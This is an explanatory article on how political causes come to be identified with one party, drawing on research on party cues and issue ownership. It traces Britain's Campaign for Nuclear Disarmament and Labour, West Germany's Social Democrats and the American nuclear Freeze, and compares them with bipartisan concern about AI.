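# Party identity in anti-nuclear movements and in public concern about AI

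## What it means for a cause to belong to one party

A political cause has a party label, which political writers also call partisan coding, when the public associates it with one party or one side of politics. In Britain and the United States, campaigns against nuclear weapons came to look like causes of the left, and the parties that took them up, Labour and the Democrats, lost elections in the 1980s. Concern about artificial intelligence (AI) has so far crossed party lines in the United States, where polls in 2025 and 2026 found majorities of both parties worried about AI and in favour of regulating it. This may give campaigners for a pause in AI development an advantage over the earlier anti-nuclear campaigners. How large the advantage is, and whether it will last, depends partly on how causes acquire party labels.

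"Ban the Bomb" was the slogan of a British movement that grew around the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in the late 1950s. Its best-known demand was unilateral disarmament, meaning that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons without waiting for other states to do the same. A second wave of protest came in the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both adding to their arsenals. Movements across Western Europe opposed the deployment of new American missiles there, while Americans campaigned for the Freeze, a mutual and verifiable halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. An AI pause is a halt to, or limit on, the development of more capable AI systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and groups such as PauseAI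 began holding protests that year. Rules on how companies build and use AI are a separate, milder demand.

### Four things that "partisan" can mean

People call an issue partisan when the two parties' voters disagree about it, when only their politicians disagree, when the public trusts one party more to deal with it, or when the activists who work on it come mostly from one side. Each claim needs its own evidence. Polls that report answers by party show whether voters disagree, and recorded votes in a legislature show whether politicians do. To find out which party the public trusts, pollsters ask which would do a better job of dealing with a given problem, one of several standard wordings in *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*.

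Politicians can divide over an issue while their voters stay close together. Views about AI in Congress now largely follow party lines, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, which draws on members' statements and bills. Yet in an AI Policy Institute poll covered by the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats favoured government review of the most advanced models. Politicians also don't all divide at the same time. Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) reported that state legislators of both parties were still cooperating on AI in early 2026.

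Activists can also take sides long before voters do. The political scientist John Zaller (2012) describes this happening with abortion in American politics in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*. Feminists fought their way into the Democratic Party against resistance from union leaders and some civil-rights leaders, and from 1976 they could ensure that its presidential nominees supported abortion rights. Religious conservatives pushed the Republican Party the other way in the 1980s and 1990s. But in 1982 the correlation between ordinary people's views on abortion and the party they identified with was only 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. By 1997 it had risen to 0.22, and to 0.36 among the best-informed people.

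A cause can also belong to a party through trust. Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other, and people can hold that belief without liking what the party does. In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan (2013) found that American parties deliver neither better results nor more popular policies on the issues they own, but they do give those issues priority in lawmaking and spending when they hold power. These reputations are hard to change. Republicans consistently led on taxes in surveys from 1981 to 2012, and Egan notes that President Bill Clinton's efforts in the 1990s to cut taxes for families and the working poor barely reduced that lead.

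### How supporters learn which side is theirs

In the usual explanation of party labels, leaders of the two parties take opposite positions and the media report the disagreement. Supporters who follow politics closely learn which position belongs to their party, and many of them adopt it. Such a signal from a party or its leaders is called a party cue. Repeated cues lead to sorting, in which people's views come to match their party because they change one or the other.

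Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* contains the best-known model of how cues work on individuals, which has three steps called receive, accept and sample. People receive a political message only if they pay enough attention to encounter and understand it. They then tend to resist messages that conflict with their existing leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict, which the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* calls the resistance axiom. A Republican may find a proposal to halt missile production sensible, but has a reason to reject it if the news presents it as a Democratic proposal. Sampling happens when people answer a pollster by averaging the considerations most accessible to them at that moment, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put it, so poll results reflect the messages people have accepted and can easily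 recall.

The clearest evidence for the model comes from the Vietnam War. American leaders mostly agreed on the war at first, and in 1964 the Senate authorised military force by 88 votes to 2. Over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. If liberals had simply been thinking the matter through, we would expect both groups to move in the same direction. Zaller's explanation is that the case for the war was prominent enough to reach people with a moderate interest in politics, while the new case against it reached only the most attentive.

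Some political views also go together without any obvious logical connection. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey, Zaller found that 84 per cent of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27 per cent of those who did not want higher taxes. A single survey cannot prove that party leaders brought these views together, since informed people might reach both by themselves. That explanation is less plausible for views on the budget deficit. In 2007, under a Republican president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem, but in 2011, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more likely to do so. The reversal was largest among the best-informed people.

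Researchers need to interview the same people more than once to tell whether they chose a party for its policies or chose policies to match their party. Gabriel Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, did this for four cases in which earlier researchers believed that campaigns had made voters judge politicians by a particular issue. Lenz found little sign of that. Instead, media attention had taught some people where the parties stood, and many of those people then adopted their own party's position. Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, extended the work to several countries and to wars, disasters and economic swings as well as campaigns. Even when an issue became prominent, voters rarely shifted their support to politicians who agreed with them on it.

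However, many people never receive the cue. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a University of California account of Lenz's book, reports that the share of voters who correctly identified the parties' policies in both of two interviews never passed 50 per cent. Those who do adopt a party position may not care about it much. The people Lenz observed repeating their party's line gave it little weight when they voted, and Zaller regards this as the most awkward result for the 1992 model. A wide gap between the parties in a poll may therefore partly reflect positions that people state but don't care much about.

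People also respond to the opposing party's position. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments about an imaginary free trade agreement, randomly varying which party supported it. Support fell significantly when respondents learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the opposing party backed it. A campaign that wants support from everyone can therefore lose some of it when one party endorses the cause enthusiastically, though experiments on an imaginary agreement cannot show how large the loss would be for a cause people already know.

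### How long sorting takes

Edward Carmines and James Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, traced the whole process for racial desegregation. They scored votes in both houses of Congress from 1945 to 1980 and compared the scores with surveys of the public. Republicans were the more liberal party on race at the start of the period and the more conservative one by the end. In the Senate the change began in 1959, after liberal northern Democrats had replaced a number of Republicans. The public had not noticed by 1960. A survey that year asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, and 22.7 per cent named the Democrats, 21.3 per cent named the Republicans, and 55.9 per cent saw no difference.

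Sorting among voters first became visible in 1963. Across the full period, the public's party alignment followed changes in Senate voting by about four years and changes in House voting by about two. Carmines and Stimson found two steps in between. People first had to see that the parties differed, and then the difference had to affect how they felt about the parties. They measured this second step by comparing how warmly racial liberals and racial conservatives felt towards each party overall. In their equations, a one-point rise in this emotional divide went with a 0.58-point rise in the alignment of party and racial attitudes in the same year, and a rise of about 0.8 points once later adjustment was included (0.58 divided by 1 − 0.27, where 0.27 is the share of the effect that carries over from one year to the next). Once the equation included feelings, knowing where the parties stood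 added nothing.

The precise figures call for some caution because Carmines and Stimson had only 15 independent surveys and assumed that perceptions and feelings did not change between elections. Race is also an unusually deep division in American politics. Carmines and Stimson expected the sequence to hold for other issues and countries, but thought it was rarely completed. Politicians send far more cues than the public can attend to, most issues stay dormant, and some that briefly divide voters soon lose their link to the parties. When the link holds, it can outlast the controversy. The parties' supporters, for example, kept moving apart on race during the 1970s, when the subject was no longer prominent.

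### The case that voters come first

In a rival account, people already disagree, and the parties' positions matter because they show voters which party fits their views. Kyle Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, restates the argument he and Alan Abramowitz made in 1998: as party leaders grew further apart from the 1970s to the 1990s, people with consistently liberal or conservative views could finally see which party matched them, and moved to it.

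Politicians may also choose their cues to fit the opinion they expect voters to hold, so some of what looks like leading opinion may be following it. Zaller came to believe that his 1992 book had understated this. President John F. Kennedy told a friendly journalist in 1963 that the United States had no prospect of staying in Vietnam, but that no president could hand territory to the Communists and then win re-election. Polls at the time did not show such a strong public commitment. Kennedy was responding to what Zaller, borrowing from the political scientist V. O. Key, calls latent opinion, which is the opinion voters are likely to hold by the next election, after the other party has attacked.

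Abortion is again good evidence because views on it are stable. In a study by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, which Zaller cites, Americans' attitudes to abortion in 1982 correlated at 0.59 with their attitudes in 1997, nearly as high as the 0.63 for party identification. When the parties diverged on abortion, women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, tended to switch parties rather than change their views. Men as a whole were more likely to adopt their party's view.

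In *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?*, Carsey and Layman (2006) generalise this pattern. People who know that the parties differ on an issue, and care about the issue, may change party over it. People who know about the difference but do not much care will change their view. *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* similarly distinguishes settled attitudes, which attention to an issue activates, from less settled ones, which it changes. The share of people in each group varies, but in at least one American panel, Levendusky found that 75 per cent of those who came into line with their party between 1994 and 1996 did so by changing their ideology. Researchers still dispute the balance between changing party and changing views. *Follow the (ISSUE) Leader?* (2019) reopened the debate over Lenz's argument, and *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) treats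 the cause of the party divide over vaccines as unresolved.

If leaders drive sorting, Saunders writes, party elites will determine what kind of issue AI becomes. If voters drive it, as Saunders expects, people will divide according to what they already think about technology, lost jobs and regulation. There is some evidence against that expectation. Political ideology did not shape support for regulating AI in the seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so voters have little ideological disagreement to sort by so far. Most people also rank AI below older political issues, and under Carsey and Layman's rule such people are likely to adopt their party's view. The leader-driven account therefore seems the better guide for now, although both parties contain prominent supporters and critics of AI, so their voters hear conflicting cues.

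### What it takes to own an issue

A cause that a party adopts also takes on that party's reputation. John Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, studied presidential elections from 1960 to 1992 and found that candidates stressed different problems, generally those on which voters already thought their party more competent. The results tended to depend on which problems worried voters. A party comes to own an issue through a record of attention to it, which persuades people that the party is sincere about solving it. A war or recession under one party may also give the other temporary ownership, which Petrocik called a lease on the issue.

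A more durable source of issue ownership is the social group that people associate with a party. Stubager and Slothuus (2012), in *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?*, tested this with a survey of 4,018 Danes after the 2007 election. Respondents' own party loyalty was the strongest influence on most issues, but beliefs about which side represented the poor or the well-off had a separate effect on whom people trusted with taxes and redistribution. This suggests that if a movement's visible members belong to groups that people already link to one party, the public may assign the cause to that party before its leaders have said anything. This is an extrapolation, because the study did not examine protest movements.

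American voters currently trust Democrats more on the environment, health care, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defence and low taxes, according to Warner's *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*. Nuclear weapons are a defence issue, so Democrats who campaign about them have to argue on a subject where voters tend to trust Republicans more, even if the proposal itself is popular. The effect on votes is probably small among committed supporters, who already think their own party more competent. Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) found that reminders of a party's ownership of an issue mattered only to independents.

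### Measuring the party gap

The simplest measure of division among voters is the party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer:

party gap = |D − R|

D is the percentage of Democrats who give the answer, and R is the percentage of Republicans who do. The vertical bars make the result positive whichever party's share is larger.

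Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans support one proposal, while 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans support another. The gap is 20 points in both cases, but only the first proposal has a majority in each party. A Republican politician would be siding with most Republican voters by backing the first proposal but opposing them by backing the second. Anyone claiming that the parties agree therefore needs to give both percentages as well as the gap.

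Small changes in the gap are weak evidence of a real shift. If the 80–60 poll had interviewed 400 people from each party, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way (1.96 times the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/400 + 0.6 × 0.4/400). A rise from 20 to 24 points in a second poll of the same size could easily be chance. The gap can also vary with the question. People who share a worry about AI may still split by party over a pause, particularly if the question says which party proposed it.

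None of this shows how much an issue matters to people when they vote or judge politicians, which is called salience. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs strict rules may never vote on that basis. *Issue ownership stability and change* (Walgrave et al., 2009) describes salience and ownership together as a key determinant of voting, and the two need separate questions. In recent Pew polling that Saunders cites, voters placed AI well below inflation, immigration, health care, abortion and crime.

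Zaller reports that asking people how strongly they feel about an issue has not given consistent results. The reversal over the deficit suggests that people are poor at distinguishing issues that matter to them personally from those that matter to them because their party is talking about them. Asking them to rank an issue against other problems is somewhat more reliable, since it forces a choice. When a campaign has support in both parties but its issue ranks low, politicians can ignore its supporters with little risk. If a party comes out against the campaign, supporters in that party are more likely to drop the cause than the party.

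## How Britain's Ban the Bomb campaign became tied to Labour

CND began as an independent campaign. Its founders, who included the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the writer J. B. Priestley and the clergyman John Collins, held their first public meeting in London in February 1958. They expected a group of eminent people to persuade a future Labour government to renounce nuclear weapons. Many people expected Labour to win the next election, while the Conservatives had announced in 1957 that Britain would rely on nuclear retaliation for its defence. Several members of CND's executive committee also belonged to Labour, including Michael Foot, a left-wing journalist who led the party in the early 1980s.

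Labour's annual conference voted on party policy, which gave campaigners a way to influence it. Trade unions affiliated to the party held most of the votes, and each union cast its votes as a single block, however narrowly its members had divided. In the 1960 defence debate, local constituency parties cast only 781,000 of 6,381,000 votes, or about 12 per cent, according to Brivati (1992) in *The Campaign for Democratic Socialism 1960-1964*. A campaign that won over a few union committees could therefore change the policy of a party that might soon be in government. CND wrote model resolutions for local parties to submit and helped to merge similar ones, so that its supporters could concentrate on one or two votes. It could not influence Conservative policy in the same way, because the Conservative conference could not bind the party's leaders.

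The left had already come close to winning a conference vote on defence in 1954, when the leadership's support for rearming West Germany survived by only 3,270,000 votes to 3,022,000. But in 1957 a resolution for unilateral disarmament lost by 5,836,000 to 781,000, after Aneurin Bevan, the left's best-known figure, argued that it would mean abandoning Britain's treaties and alliances. Harris, Kincaid and colleagues, who were young left-wing activists, wrote in *Labour and the Bomb* (1962) that the unilateralists never answered this point. The unilateralists' prospects improved mainly because of Frank Cousins, a sympathiser who had become head of the Transport and General Workers' Union in 1956 and controlled about a million votes.

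Many in CND disliked depending on a party. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall, writing as a supporter, described a love-hate relationship in which CND wanted to influence parties while staying independent of them. In *CND and the Labour Party*, Hall (1963) advised CND "to close no doors, but to hold every station". But going without Labour was hardly practical. A breakaway group ran candidates in two constituencies in 1964 and won 1,534 votes.

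### Who the campaigners were

About three-quarters of CND's early supporters voted Labour. The best-known study of them is the sociologist Frank Parkin's *Middle Class Radicalism* (1968), which surveyed several hundred people in 42 branches. Sedgwick (1968) notes in *They're Talking About Me*, a review for a socialist journal, that only 44 of them were workers. Both working-class and middle-class respondents wanted the state to take over all major industries, raise unemployment benefit substantially and give trade unions better legal protection. These views were a much clearer sign that CND was a Labour cause than its supporters' class was, since most middle-class people voted Conservative.

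Parkin concluded that middle-class members joined largely to express their values and cared less about whether the campaign achieved anything. Sedgwick thought the data had a more ordinary explanation, that these were centre-left people with fairly consistent political opinions. The survey's timing is also a problem, because Parkin collected the answers in 1965 and 1966, when CND had shrunk to a fraction of its former size. *In Their Own Words* (Anderson, 1989) makes the same complaint about questionnaires sent out after the peak. People who stay in a declining movement are probably more political than those who once marched with it. But a small survey of the 1959 march from the nuclear weapons centre at Aldermaston, cited by Harris and colleagues, also found a heavily middle-class crowd.

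Parkin's chapter on younger members suggested that, unlike older members, they took up CND before they had any wider political outlook. The movement may have introduced them to the left, which would have strengthened its association with Labour from within.

### The Scarborough vote

Labour lost the 1959 election, its third defeat in a row. Its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, then antagonised the unions by trying to rewrite the party's commitment to public ownership. In early 1960 the government cancelled Blue Streak, the missile meant to carry Britain's future bombs, and Gaitskell was left defending an independent deterrent that the Conservatives might be giving up. Brivati cites polls from this period in which support for CND reached 33 per cent of the public and 41 per cent of Labour voters.

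That spring and summer the unions decided how to vote at the Labour conference. A committee of the engineers' union backed unilateral disarmament by 38 votes to 14, which committed the union's 697,000 conference votes to it. The railwaymen committed their 272,000 by 39 votes to 38. The shop workers passed one motion for the official policy and another against it. The miners and the general workers supported Gaitskell, but Cousins cast the transport workers' million votes for disarmament without a mandate from the union. Woodrow Wyatt, a Labour politician, complained that Cousins treated those votes as private property (The Spectator, 1960).

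At the Scarborough conference in October, both sides argued about how to win elections. Sam Watson of the miners' union, who opened the defence debate for the leadership, told the delegates that the British electorate, not they, would decide Labour's future. Cousins argued that a party with three defeats behind it would gain from offering the country something new. Gaitskell objected that unilateralism led logically to leaving NATO, the Western military alliance, and that voters would despise MPs who changed their minds overnight because a conference had told them to. He did not treat Britain's own bomb as a matter of principle. He promised to "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse the conference's decision.

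The conference passed the transport workers' resolution by 43,000 votes and the engineers' more plainly unilateralist one by 407,000, and it rejected the leadership's policy by 297,000. If one more member of the railwaymen's committee had sided with Gaitskell, and the union had cast its 272,000 votes his way on all three motions, each margin would have shifted by 544,000, enough to reverse every result.

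Labour was now officially a party of unilateral disarmament, although most of its MPs opposed the policy and, by one estimate that Brivati quotes, 65 per cent of the constituency vote had gone against it. The press attacked the decision as undemocratic. In extracts reprinted in the World Socialist Movement's *The Leader and the Labour Party*, the Guardian objects to giving one man a million votes, and the Daily Herald reports that more than four in five Labour supporters wanted Britain and America to keep the bomb "so long as Russia keeps hers". That condition made a large difference in later polls too.

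### How Gaitskell won the vote back

A group of Gaitskell's supporters launched the Campaign for Democratic Socialism two weeks after Scarborough, with Bill Rodgers as its organiser. They copied some of CND's methods, circulating their own resolutions, and used friendly officials to find out which union delegates they might persuade. Brivati found evidence of the group's activity in 26 of 73 unions. In leaflets, they warned that a unilateralist Labour Party would never be in government to carry out its policy.

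In 1961 the engineers, shop workers, railwaymen and several smaller unions changed sides, and the conference at Blackpool restored the official policy. It is uncertain how much Rodgers's group contributed. Earlier historians gave most of the credit to Gaitskell's leadership, and Brivati also credits the unions' wish to end the quarrel. Support for the leadership among constituency parties slipped from about 65 to 60 per cent, so the reversal came from union leaders and committees, who had also brought in the unilateralist policy.

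Public support had also fallen by April 1961, when Gallup found only 19 per cent of voters, and 28 per cent of Labour voters, in favour of unilateral disarmament. The drop from the 1960 peak was about as large among the whole public as among Labour voters, so party cues from Gaitskell cannot explain all of it. Brivati attributes part of the drop to a breakaway group's increasingly desperate sit-down protests, which opponents used against CND as a whole.

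After Gaitskell died in 1963, Harold Wilson led Labour back towards opposing an independent British bomb, arguing that it was a poor use of NATO's resources. CND wanted Britain to disarm as a political act that would start wider disarmament in Europe, and Hall thought Labour's and CND's aims would coincide only at first. Wilson won the 1964 election and kept the submarines that carried Britain's Polaris missiles. By then a treaty banning most nuclear tests had met one of the campaign's demands, and many activists were turning to the Vietnam War. CND had only a few thousand national members for most of the 1970s.

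### The policy returns under Foot

CND revived after December 1979, when NATO decided to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Its national membership rose from about 4,300 that year to 50,000 in 1982. Labour had lost office in 1979 and was moving left. Its 1980 conference voted for unilateral disarmament, and a month later its MPs elected Foot as leader. But in a 1980 Gallup poll cited by *British defence policy* (1987), 61 per cent of Labour voters thought that giving up nuclear weapons was a bad idea and 26 per cent thought it a good one.

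Anyone who followed the news could see that the movement was close to Labour. Foot and Tony Benn, another leading Labour left-winger, were among the main speakers at a huge CND rally in London in 1981. Brent's *CND* mentions banners reading "Jobs not Bombs", although Brent thought the crowd was as middle-class as ever. In 1984 the Daily Telegraph published an opponent's letter, *The Anatomy of the CND*, which claimed that all six of CND's newly elected national officers were Labour or socialist activists. There was a group called Tories Against Cruise and Trident, but it was small and had little effect on the Conservative Party.

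The dispute also helped to split Labour. Rodgers, by now a former cabinet minister, left in 1981 with Roy Jenkins, David Owen and Shirley Williams to found the Social Democratic Party (SDP), which formed an Alliance with the Liberals. The four objected to Labour's positions on disarmament and Europe, and to new rules that gave unions and local activists a say in choosing the leader. Several of these conflicts figured in the Mitcham and Morden by-election of June 1982. Bruce Douglas-Mann, who had supported Rodgers's campaign in the 1960s, had left Labour for the SDP and resigned the seat to seek a new mandate. CND (1982), in a leaflet headed "Vote CND", asked people to support whichever candidates opposed the new missiles. The Conservatives took the seat while the Falklands war was still going on.

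Labour's 1982 conference passed one unilateralist resolution by only 3,433,000 votes to 3,401,000, but passed a milder one with 4.9 million votes in favour. The party's manifesto for the June 1983 election promised a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament. Labour would cancel Trident, the planned successor to Polaris, and refuse the cruise missiles. It would also include Polaris in arms negotiations, but the manifesto did not make clear what would happen if the talks failed. During the campaign James Callaghan, Labour's previous prime minister, publicly opposed giving up Polaris unilaterally. Voters could therefore have disliked the policy itself, the confusion about it or the party's public disagreement over it.

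The Conservatives campaigned hard on the subject. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, set up a unit in the ministry to answer CND. HM Government (1983) made the case for cruise missiles in a public leaflet, explaining that NATO's older aircraft were vulnerable and that successful talks with the Soviet Union could still change the plan. Ministers had begun calling unilateral disarmament "one-sided disarmament", which sounds like a bad bargain. Hansard (1983) records the defence minister Peter Blaker using the phrase in February and pointing out that even most Labour voters opposed the policy. That May, the Labour MP David Winnick accused the government of smearing its critics because it had lost the argument on cruise (Hansard, 1983).

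### Two questions with different answers

Winnick had some evidence for this. *Public Opinion Background Note 146*, a Conservative polling briefing from January 1983, collected two national surveys on nuclear weapons. They showed that the public sided with the Conservatives on unilateral disarmament but against them on both new missile systems.

| Position, January 1983 | All | Conservative | Labour | Alliance | Party gap (Labour and Conservative) |
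|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain should give up nuclear weapons even if others keep theirs (MORI) | 23% | 12% | 37% | 22% | 25 points |
| Britain should abandon nuclear weapons whatever others do (Marplan) | 21% | 8% | 38% | 23% | 30 points |
| Disapprove of cruise missiles in Britain (Marplan) | 61% | 44% | 79% | 69% | 35 points |
| Disapprove of buying Trident (Marplan) | 56% | 38% | 71% | 69% | 33 points |

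The party gap was wider on cruise missiles than on unilateral disarmament, yet cruise was a much better issue for campaigners. Conservative voters were evenly divided over the missiles, with 44 per cent on each side, and Alliance voters were strongly opposed to them. Unilateral disarmament lacked a majority even among Labour supporters. In the MORI survey, 93 per cent wanted Britain to share control of any cruise missiles on its soil, and only 2 per cent would leave control to the Americans.

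Opinion on unilateral disarmament was stable. In the MORI polls listed in Ipsos' *Nuclear weapons and disarmament*, support ranged from 19 to 32 per cent between 1981 and 1987, and opposition never fell below 60 per cent. Opinion on cruise missiles moved more. Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* shows 54 per cent against in January 1983, 42 per cent against and 44 per cent in favour in May, a month before the election, and about half against again by late October. The wording changed between surveys, so some of this movement may not be real. But the two issues also differed within a single sample in October 1983, when 73 per cent opposed unilateral disarmament and 51 per cent opposed cruise missiles, according to Ipsos' *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons*. In the same poll, 73 per cent believed that America would fire the missiles even if the British government objected.

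Campaigners on either side could get a favourable poll result by choosing the question. Laurence (1985) describes two Gallup polls conducted within weeks of each other. In the first, for a right-wing pressure group, 68 per cent of people favoured keeping the British bomb as long as the Russians had theirs. In the other, for CND, more people seemed to oppose a defence policy based on nuclear weapons than support it.

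### Did disarmament lose Labour the elections?

The policy almost certainly lost Labour votes in 1983. In 1979 only 2 per cent of people told Gallup that defence had affected how they voted. *British defence policy* reports that by 1983 one poll placed defence second only to unemployment as an influence, and that the Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on keeping British nuclear weapons. Among people who had thought of deserting Labour, 42 per cent gave defence as the main reason. *The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election* (1986) estimates that the net loss was considerable, but that Labour could have reduced it, or perhaps gained votes, by stressing Britain's lack of control over American weapons. *Class attitudes and electoral politics in Britain 1974-1983* (1987) found that views on nuclear weapons and on socialism were the most salient political attitudes in the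 election.

The policy is much less likely to have decided who won. Labour's share of the vote fell from 36.9 per cent in 1979 to 27.6 per cent in 1983, a loss of 9.3 points. If defence caused 42 per cent of that loss, or 3.9 points, and all of those voters went straight to the Conservatives, then without the policy Labour would have had 31.5 per cent and the Conservatives 38.5 per cent instead of 42.4. The Conservatives would still have led by 7 points, as they did when they won in 1979. This estimate is rough, because people who think about leaving a party do not always leave, and the net fall hides voters who moved in both directions. But assuming that all of those voters went to the Conservatives probably overstates the policy's effect on the Conservative lead, since the Conservative share fell slightly in 1983 while the Alliance took 25.4 per cent, nearly twice what the Liberals had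 won alone in 1979.

The SDP split is therefore one of the main rival explanations for Labour's defeat. openDemocracy's *Pro-nuclear propaganda in 1983* argues that the split, economic change and skilful Conservative advertising did far more damage than Labour's disarmament policy. But that policy was one of the reasons for the split, so it bears some of the blame for the damage the split did.

The effect of the Falklands war is equally hard to isolate. Gallup put the Conservatives at about 23 per cent in December 1981, four months before Argentina invaded the islands, and at 43.5 per cent by early September 1982. In January 1983, 56 per cent of respondents said the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had come out of the war with most credit. Researchers disagree about how much of the recovery came from the war and how much from lower inflation and growing optimism about the economy. Victory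 may also have made people more interested in defence and less willing to trust Labour with it.

In the Gallup survey in *Public Opinion Background Note 146*, Labour was 12.5 points behind overall, even though 79 per cent called unemployment the country's most urgent problem and Labour led by 18 points as the party best able to deal with it. The Conservatives led by 32 points on defence, but they also led on inflation, strikes, and law and order. Forty-nine per cent were satisfied with Thatcher as prime minister, and 17 per cent with Foot as Labour leader. A different defence policy would not have fixed most of these weaknesses.

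Two elections in 1987 allow a rough comparison. Neil Kinnock, who replaced Foot, kept Labour's non-nuclear policy but paired it with more spending on conventional forces. *Selling or Selling Out Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) concludes that Kinnock moved towards orthodox positions as he came closer to power. Conservative posters in 1987 showed a soldier with raised hands above the words "Labour's policy on arms". Anderson complains in *Too Little Too Late* that Labour's publicists simply told campaigners to change the subject if anyone raised defence. Labour lost again, but its share of the vote rose to 30.8 per cent. New Zealand's Labour government, which had banned visits by nuclear-armed ships, won re-election the same year.

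Kinnock persuaded Labour to drop unilateral disarmament in 1989, but the party still lost the next election in 1992. Its poor reputation on defence persisted after the policy changed. Among people who considered defence important, the Conservatives led Labour by 26 points in 1995 and 1996, according to Ipsos' *Best Party On Key Issues*. Labour then won by a landslide in 1997, so a party can be far behind on an issue and still win if people are voting on something else.

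### The West German comparison

West Germany's Social Democrats took up the cause earlier. In 1958 they joined trade unionists, church figures and scientists in a campaign called Fight Atomic Death, which opposed plans to equip the West German army to use nuclear weapons. Polls showed that large majorities agreed with them. The main electoral test came that July in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, where the Social Democrats rose from 34.5 to 39.2 per cent of the vote. But the Christian Democrats, who governed nationally and supported the plans, rose from 41.3 to 50.5 per cent and won an absolute majority. The Social Democrats let the campaign fade, and in 1960 they accepted membership of NATO as the basis of their foreign policy.

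The missile dispute of the 1980s put West Germany's Social Democrats in a different position from Labour. Their chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had been a leading advocate of NATO's 1979 decision, and opponents of the missiles could vote for a new party, the Greens. The Social Democrats lost the March 1983 election, falling from 42.9 to 38.2 per cent of the vote, while the Greens entered the national parliament for the first time with 5.6 per cent. The Social Democrats did not formally reject the missiles until a special conference that November.

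## How the American nuclear Freeze went from both parties to one

At the start of the 1980s, American campaigners called on both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had been speaking to peace groups since 1975, and several of them wanted the United States to stop unilaterally. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg urged one of these groups in December 1979 to include the Soviet Union in the halt. If they did, Forsberg told them, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

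Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980. It argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt would favour neither country and would make deep cuts possible later. The idea was not yet associated with either party. President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, had suggested a freeze in the 1960s, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, had proposed a freeze on deployment in 1979. The idea was also much easier to explain than most arms control, and Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) attributes much of its power to that.

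The organisers tried to keep the campaign from looking left-wing. They turned down offers of space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St Louis, in the Midwest. But many of the leaders were pacifists or long-standing critics of military policy, and Randall Kehler, the first national coordinator, had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War. Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, also intended from the start to take the issue into elections. Their plan for 1980 to 1984 was to do this after winning over peace organisations, then major interest groups, then the wider public.

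### Votes in towns and states

Some local activists put the freeze to voters much earlier than planned. In November 1980, people in part of western Massachusetts voted on a mutual freeze along with the presidential race, and 59 of 62 towns approved it. The historian Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, reports that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Ronald Reagan won. If both counts cover the same places, the freeze won all 29 towns that Reagan lost, and its only three defeats came in towns he carried. Support was only slightly weaker where Republicans did well. Town totals cannot show how many individuals voted for both Reagan and the freeze, especially since Reagan could win a town with well under half the vote in a three-candidate race.

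In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the Freeze. That autumn it was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the American electorate. It won about 60 per cent of the total vote and passed in nine of the ten states, losing only in Arizona, and in all but three of the localities. In New Jersey it passed in every county, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. None of these votes was binding, so people could support the Freeze without weighing the consequences of carrying it out.

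California was the closest of the large contests. Volunteers collected more than 750,000 signatures to put the measure on the ballot, and the campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements. Reagan went to his home state in July to warn that a freeze would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail. The measure passed by 52 per cent to 48. On the same day, Californians elected the Republican Pete Wilson, who opposed the Freeze, to the Senate over Governor Jerry Brown, who supported it. Some voters must have backed both the Freeze and Wilson, or voted in only one of the two contests, so the Freeze was not deciding whom they elected.

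### What the polls measured

The Freeze had even larger majorities in national polls. Wittner cites an average of 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against in five polls from 1983, almost exactly the same as in six polls from 1982. These averages do not separate Republicans from Democrats, so the party gap has to be estimated indirectly. One clue is a poll commissioned by the National Association of Evangelicals and reported in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983). Evangelicals, an increasingly important group for Republicans, favoured an American–Soviet agreement for an "immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons" by 60 per cent to 18.

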